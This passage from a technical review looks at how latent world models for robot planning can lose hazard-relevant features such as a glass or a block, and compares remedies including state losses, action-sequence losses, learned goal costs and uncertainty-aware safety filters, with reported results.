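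Fine-tuning also creates a problem for planners, because a predictor trained on the old latents stops working. Tabbara and colleagues avoided this by having the fine-tuned filters score the current latent and action directly. With frozen encoders, they could also test filters that first predicted the next latent. In ManiSkill, prediction raised violations from 1.88 to 8.14 for R3M and lowered them from 3.52 to 1.86 for the DINOv2 patches. R3M's latents contained the information the filter needed, but the predictor didn't preserve it. A planner like V-JEPA 2-AC can't skip prediction, so anyone who fine-tuned its encoder would have to retrain the predictor.

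### Tying the latent to physical measurements

Instead of labeling failures, a developer can require that the latent reveal the physical state of the scene. In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network G to compute the measured state s<sub>t</sub> from two consecutive latents, and let its error also train the encoder:

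$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}} = \lVert G(z_{t-1}, z_t) - s_t \rVert^2$$

Two latents are necessary because s<sub>t</sub> includes speeds. The model was a small JEPA built like LeWorldModel, and it already had an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains it to infer actions. Adding the state loss raised planning success from 94 to 100 percent in TwoRoom, from 63 to 85 in Reacher, from 83 to 98 in PushT and from 85 to 87 in Cube.

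Zeng and colleagues applied a similar loss to both real and predicted latents, which also trained the predictor to preserve the state. Combined with four other losses, it raised LeWorldModel's success on Cube from 69.7 to 81.7 percent. The share of comparisons in which a physically distant frame looked at least as close as a nearby one fell from 45.5 to 32.8 percent. Most of the improvement seems to depend on the other losses, though. Across four tasks, all five losses together raised average success from 79.9 to 86.5 percent, but the state loss alone raised it only to 81.8 percent and did worse than LeWorldModel on Reacher and PushT.

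The robot needs no extra sensors after training, but during training somebody has to measure every quantity the loss is meant to protect. A simulator provides a cube's position automatically. In a real kitchen, a developer would need to track each glass and each hand, and record whether each glass is cracked.

### What recorded actions can protect

An inverse-dynamics loss requires less because it needs only the robot's own actions. Toso and colleagues designed theirs to protect unstable modes, directions where a small deviation grows unless the robot corrects it, such as the tilt of a balanced pole. They proved that a controller that receives only latents can stabilize a linear system if and only if every mode that does not decay, including every unstable one, shows up in those latents over time. They also proved that ordinary next-step training with a penalty against collapse can reach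 its lowest possible loss even when the encoder drops every unstable mode.

Consider a system with two quantities, p and q, and an action a:

$$p_{t+1} = 1.2\,p_t + a_t, \qquad q_{t+1} = 0.5\,q_t + a_t$$

If the encoder keeps only q, the predictor can forecast the latent exactly, because q doesn't depend on p. Meanwhile, without corrective action, a deviation of 0.01 in p grows to about 2.4 in 30 steps.

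Reconstructing one action at a time would not help here. Since a<sub>t</sub> equals q<sub>t+1</sub> − 0.5q<sub>t</sub>, the loss can be zero even if the encoder drops p. But suppose the network has to reconstruct two actions from the first and last latents, starting from p = q = 0. A push of 2 followed by no push ends at q = 1, and so does no push followed by a push of 1. Only p distinguishes the two, ending at 2.4 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the encoder has to keep it. This is why Toso and colleagues' loss covers a whole sequence of actions.

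The tests of the action loss used encoders trained from scratch on simulator images and motion measurements. On CartPole, where a cart moves to balance a pole, a simple linear controller derived from each learned model succeeded in none of ten trials with the standard loss and in all ten with the action loss. A CEM planner succeeded in all ten with either loss, so the standard latents had kept enough information for a planner that could keep correcting its plan. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, planning depended on the loss. The robot moved forward an average of 0.06 and 0.66 meters with two versions of standard training, 9.15 meters with the action loss, and 14.43 meters when the planner used the true simulator.

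As with the block in the maze, the guarantee does not cover anything the robot's actions cannot affect, such as a hand that a person moves. The loss can also lower performance on tasks where nothing is unstable. In Liu and colleagues' Reacher tests, the model with only an inverse-dynamics loss reached 63 percent of goals, compared with a published 86 percent for LeWorldModel. Zeng and colleagues found a smaller gap in the same direction.

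### A better cost on the same latent

If the latent holds the feature and the cost misreads it, the encoder can stay as it is. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, worked with a large frozen I-JEPA encoder. They added a small network, the adapter, that transforms the predicted latent and the goal latent before the planner measures the distance between them. The planner practiced from starting points near each goal, then from gradually farther away. On successful runs, training pushed the cost of later observations below that of earlier ones:

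$$\mathcal{L} = \max\{0,\; m + c(\text{later}) - c(\text{earlier})\}$$

With a margin m of 0.1, a later cost of 0.5 and an earlier cost of 0.4, the loss is 0.2. It reaches zero once the later cost is at least 0.1 below the earlier one.

In DotWall, where a ball has to pass through a doorway between two rooms, the adapter raised success from 27 to 49 of 50 trials. Success rose from 6 to 24 of 25 when the ball and the goal were in different rooms, and from 82 to 96 percent in a U-shaped maze. The encoder and predictor did not change, so I-JEPA's latents must already have held the necessary information, but the raw distance did not capture it well.

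Training the adapter took 6,121 runs in DotWall, where a starting position has only two coordinates. It also required a signal of whether each run reached the goal. To improve a guardrail, the method would need a signal of harm. Without one, a run that smashes a glass and then reaches the goal counts as a success, so training would teach the adapter to treat the states along that route as progress.

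### Caution when the predictor is unsure

A filter can also treat an unreliable prediction as a failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, did this with a Dreamer world model. They trained several small predictors on the same data from different starting weights. Each predictor outputs a probability distribution over the next latent, and the uncertainty u is the spread of the pooled distribution minus the average spread of the individual ones. This makes u zero when all the predictors give the same distribution, even a broad one that reflects a random outcome. It is large when they give narrow distributions around different latents, which suggests that the training data did not cover the situation.

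The safety margin of a predicted state is then

$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\varepsilon - u)\}$$

where ℓ is a classifier trained on known failures, κ is a positive constant and ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty. A negative margin counts as a failure, so the filter learns to turn back before it reaches either a known hazard or an unfamiliar situation. Conformal calibration sets ε from held-out recordings, so that familiar movements rarely exceed it. This limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit the share of hazards the filter misses, as the conformal thresholds for the rice bottle and the maze did.

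In the main simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table gives results in percent over 1,000 starting positions. The last row uses the total spread of the predictions, including ordinary randomness.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
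| Known failures and disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 38 |
| Known failures and total spread | 54 | 18 | 28 | 51 |

Adding disagreement cut failures by a third, but the filter then replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. Using the total spread reduced failures slightly more, but the robot finished fewer tasks than with no filter.

Predictors trained on the same data can also agree when they are wrong. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictors' disagreement stayed low, and a filter that relied on it let the car hit an obstacle. Their own filter measures prediction error by comparing each predicted latent with the latent of the frame that follows. It sets a radius based on recent errors, widens the radius when errors exceed it too often, and judges each action by the least safe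 latent within that radius of the prediction. On the slippery patch, the errors rose and the filter steered the car away in time.

This needs no new labels, but it does need a few wrong predictions before the accident, and a glass that breaks at the first touch may not produce any. Neither method helps if the encoder leaves the glass out of the latent. The predictors then receive a familiar latent, and the predicted and observed latents can match even while the glass is breaking.

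### Why labels worked in one study and barely helped in another

Pendharkar fully restored a missing patch by adding reward labels to a JEPA's training, and labeling only 2 percent of transitions was enough to pass his threshold. Mootz and colleagues added safety labels to their maze model's training, but the resulting filter still treated the two scenes alike in nearly all of their test pairs. Both studies used the labels to train the encoder itself, though they differ in most other respects.

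| | Pendharkar's patch | Block in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 12 × 12 pixels, gray | Two 64 × 64 color frames |
| Position of the feature | Always the same corner | One of seven cells |
| Change over time | Random at every step | Fixed throughout an episode |
| Label | Whether the action matched the patch | Whether the ball would touch a wall or the block |
| Other losses | Latent prediction, variance penalty | Latent prediction, action reconstruction |
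| Result | Probe accuracy rose from 0.51 to 1.00 | Scene pairs told apart rose from 0 to 10 percent |

A shortage of labels can't be the reason, because Pendharkar's encoder needed only about 1,000 labeled transitions for perfect accuracy and the maze training set had 96,000. Interference from the prediction loss doesn't fit the results either. Keeping the random patch makes the next latent harder to predict, but keeping a motionless block does not, so if the prediction loss were the obstacle, the block should have been easier to restore.

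A more promising explanation is how much the labels depend on the feature. An encoder that leaves out the patch can predict Pendharkar's reward no better than a coin flip. In the maze, most hazards involved walls instead of the block, and the published error rates give a rough upper limit on the block's share. The filter on the planner's latent accepted 1.8 percent of all hazards and 15.3 percent of those caused by the block. Even if every hazard it accepted involved the block, the block would account for about 12 percent of all hazards. Hazards were 16.8 percent of all transitions, so the block caused a hazard in at most roughly 2 percent of transitions. An encoder that ignored the block would therefore lose little accuracy on the safety labels.

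But a weak incentive does not fully explain the result, because the separate encoder learned to register the block from the same labels. That encoder had a different architecture and no other losses to satisfy, and it also learned to predict a quantity the paper calls brake time. The evidence does not show which of these differences mattered. The study reports only one weight for the label loss in joint training, so a higher weight might have worked.

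The conflict may also be smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Pendharkar used a probe to look for the patch, while Mootz and colleagues tested whether a calibrated filter changed its decision. Their labels did affect the latent, raising the typical distance between paired scenes about 900-fold, to roughly 1 percent of the distance between unrelated scenes. A probe for the block might have found it in the latent.

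Two experiments would help narrow down the explanations. One would change the reward in Pendharkar's task so that it depends on the patch in only 2 percent of transitions. The other would train the maze model with a range of label weights. If the patch disappeared in the first experiment and the block came back in the second, the strength of the incentive would be the likely cause.

### The hazard nobody named

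Every label-based remedy requires someone to name the hazard beforehand. Unlabeled features can still disappear, as Pendharkar's patch did when the reward did not depend on it. If a developer labels broken glasses but forgets hot pans, the labels don't train the encoder to keep signs of heat. Physical-state losses have the same limitation. In Zeng and colleagues' two-room task, the state loss covered only the agent's position, and success fell sharply when the background or texture changed.

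The hazard can also be specified after training, when the robot is in use. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) gave a Dreamer model a filter that accepts a picture of the outcome to avoid, such as objects swept into a certain part of a table. During training, any recorded image could serve as the forbidden outcome, so the filter learned to avoid whatever outcome it was shown. They report that it performed about as well as filters trained for one fixed hazard. But similarity between raw latents did not match people's idea of a similar failure well enough, so they trained an extra network with supervision to correct it. The method also requires someone to think of the hazard and supply the picture.

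Broad pretraining is a more ambitious remedy. An encoder trained on a million hours of varied video may retain information about hot pans, hands and glasses without anyone listing them. Tabbara and colleagues' study partly supports this, because several of its frozen encoders represented the distance to an obstacle even though none had been trained on the study's safety tasks. Their results in CARLA were much weaker, and good features did not produce good filters. Pretraining can encode a hazard in the latent, but the guardrail still needs a way to identify it as a hazard.

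Reconstruction is the most direct way to keep unnamed features, and it kept Pendharkar's patch whether or not the reward depended on the patch. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) gives the usual objection, that predicting pixels uses up capacity on texture and lighting. Cui and colleagues tested planning in a simple simulation whose observations mixed useful features with irrelevant and random ones. On goals 25 steps away, success dropped substantially for models that predicted future observations and stayed noticeably higher for models that predicted latents. However, *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?* (2026) made the comparison more even by adding latent prediction to reconstruction models, and did not reach a categorical verdict against reconstruction.

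Reconstruction may also protect small objects less well than Pendharkar's result suggests. His patch filled 6 percent of the image, while a hand that covers two of V-JEPA 2-AC's 256 patches fills only 0.8 percent. Blurring out the hand would therefore add little to an error averaged over all pixels.

The remaining remedy is to avoid situations unlike those in the model's training data, which can work without any examples of failure. In one of Seo and colleagues' tests, a simulated car learned only from 1,000 safe drives that never entered the forbidden area. Treating high disagreement as danger let the filter classify safe and unsafe states with a balanced accuracy of 0.94. In that test, the unfamiliar area was also the dangerous one. In a home, the same method could flag a harmless new tablecloth and miss the risk of breaking a familiar mug.

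A stricter threshold also makes the filter refuse many safe actions. In the maze, the filter on the planner's latent refused 4 percent of safe actions when its threshold was set to accept 20 percent of hazards. It refused 30 percent when set to accept 2 percent of hazards, and 67 percent when set to accept 0.2 percent. A better latent would prevent only some of these refusals, since the same kind of classifier refused 60 percent of safe actions at the strictest setting even when given the block's exact position.
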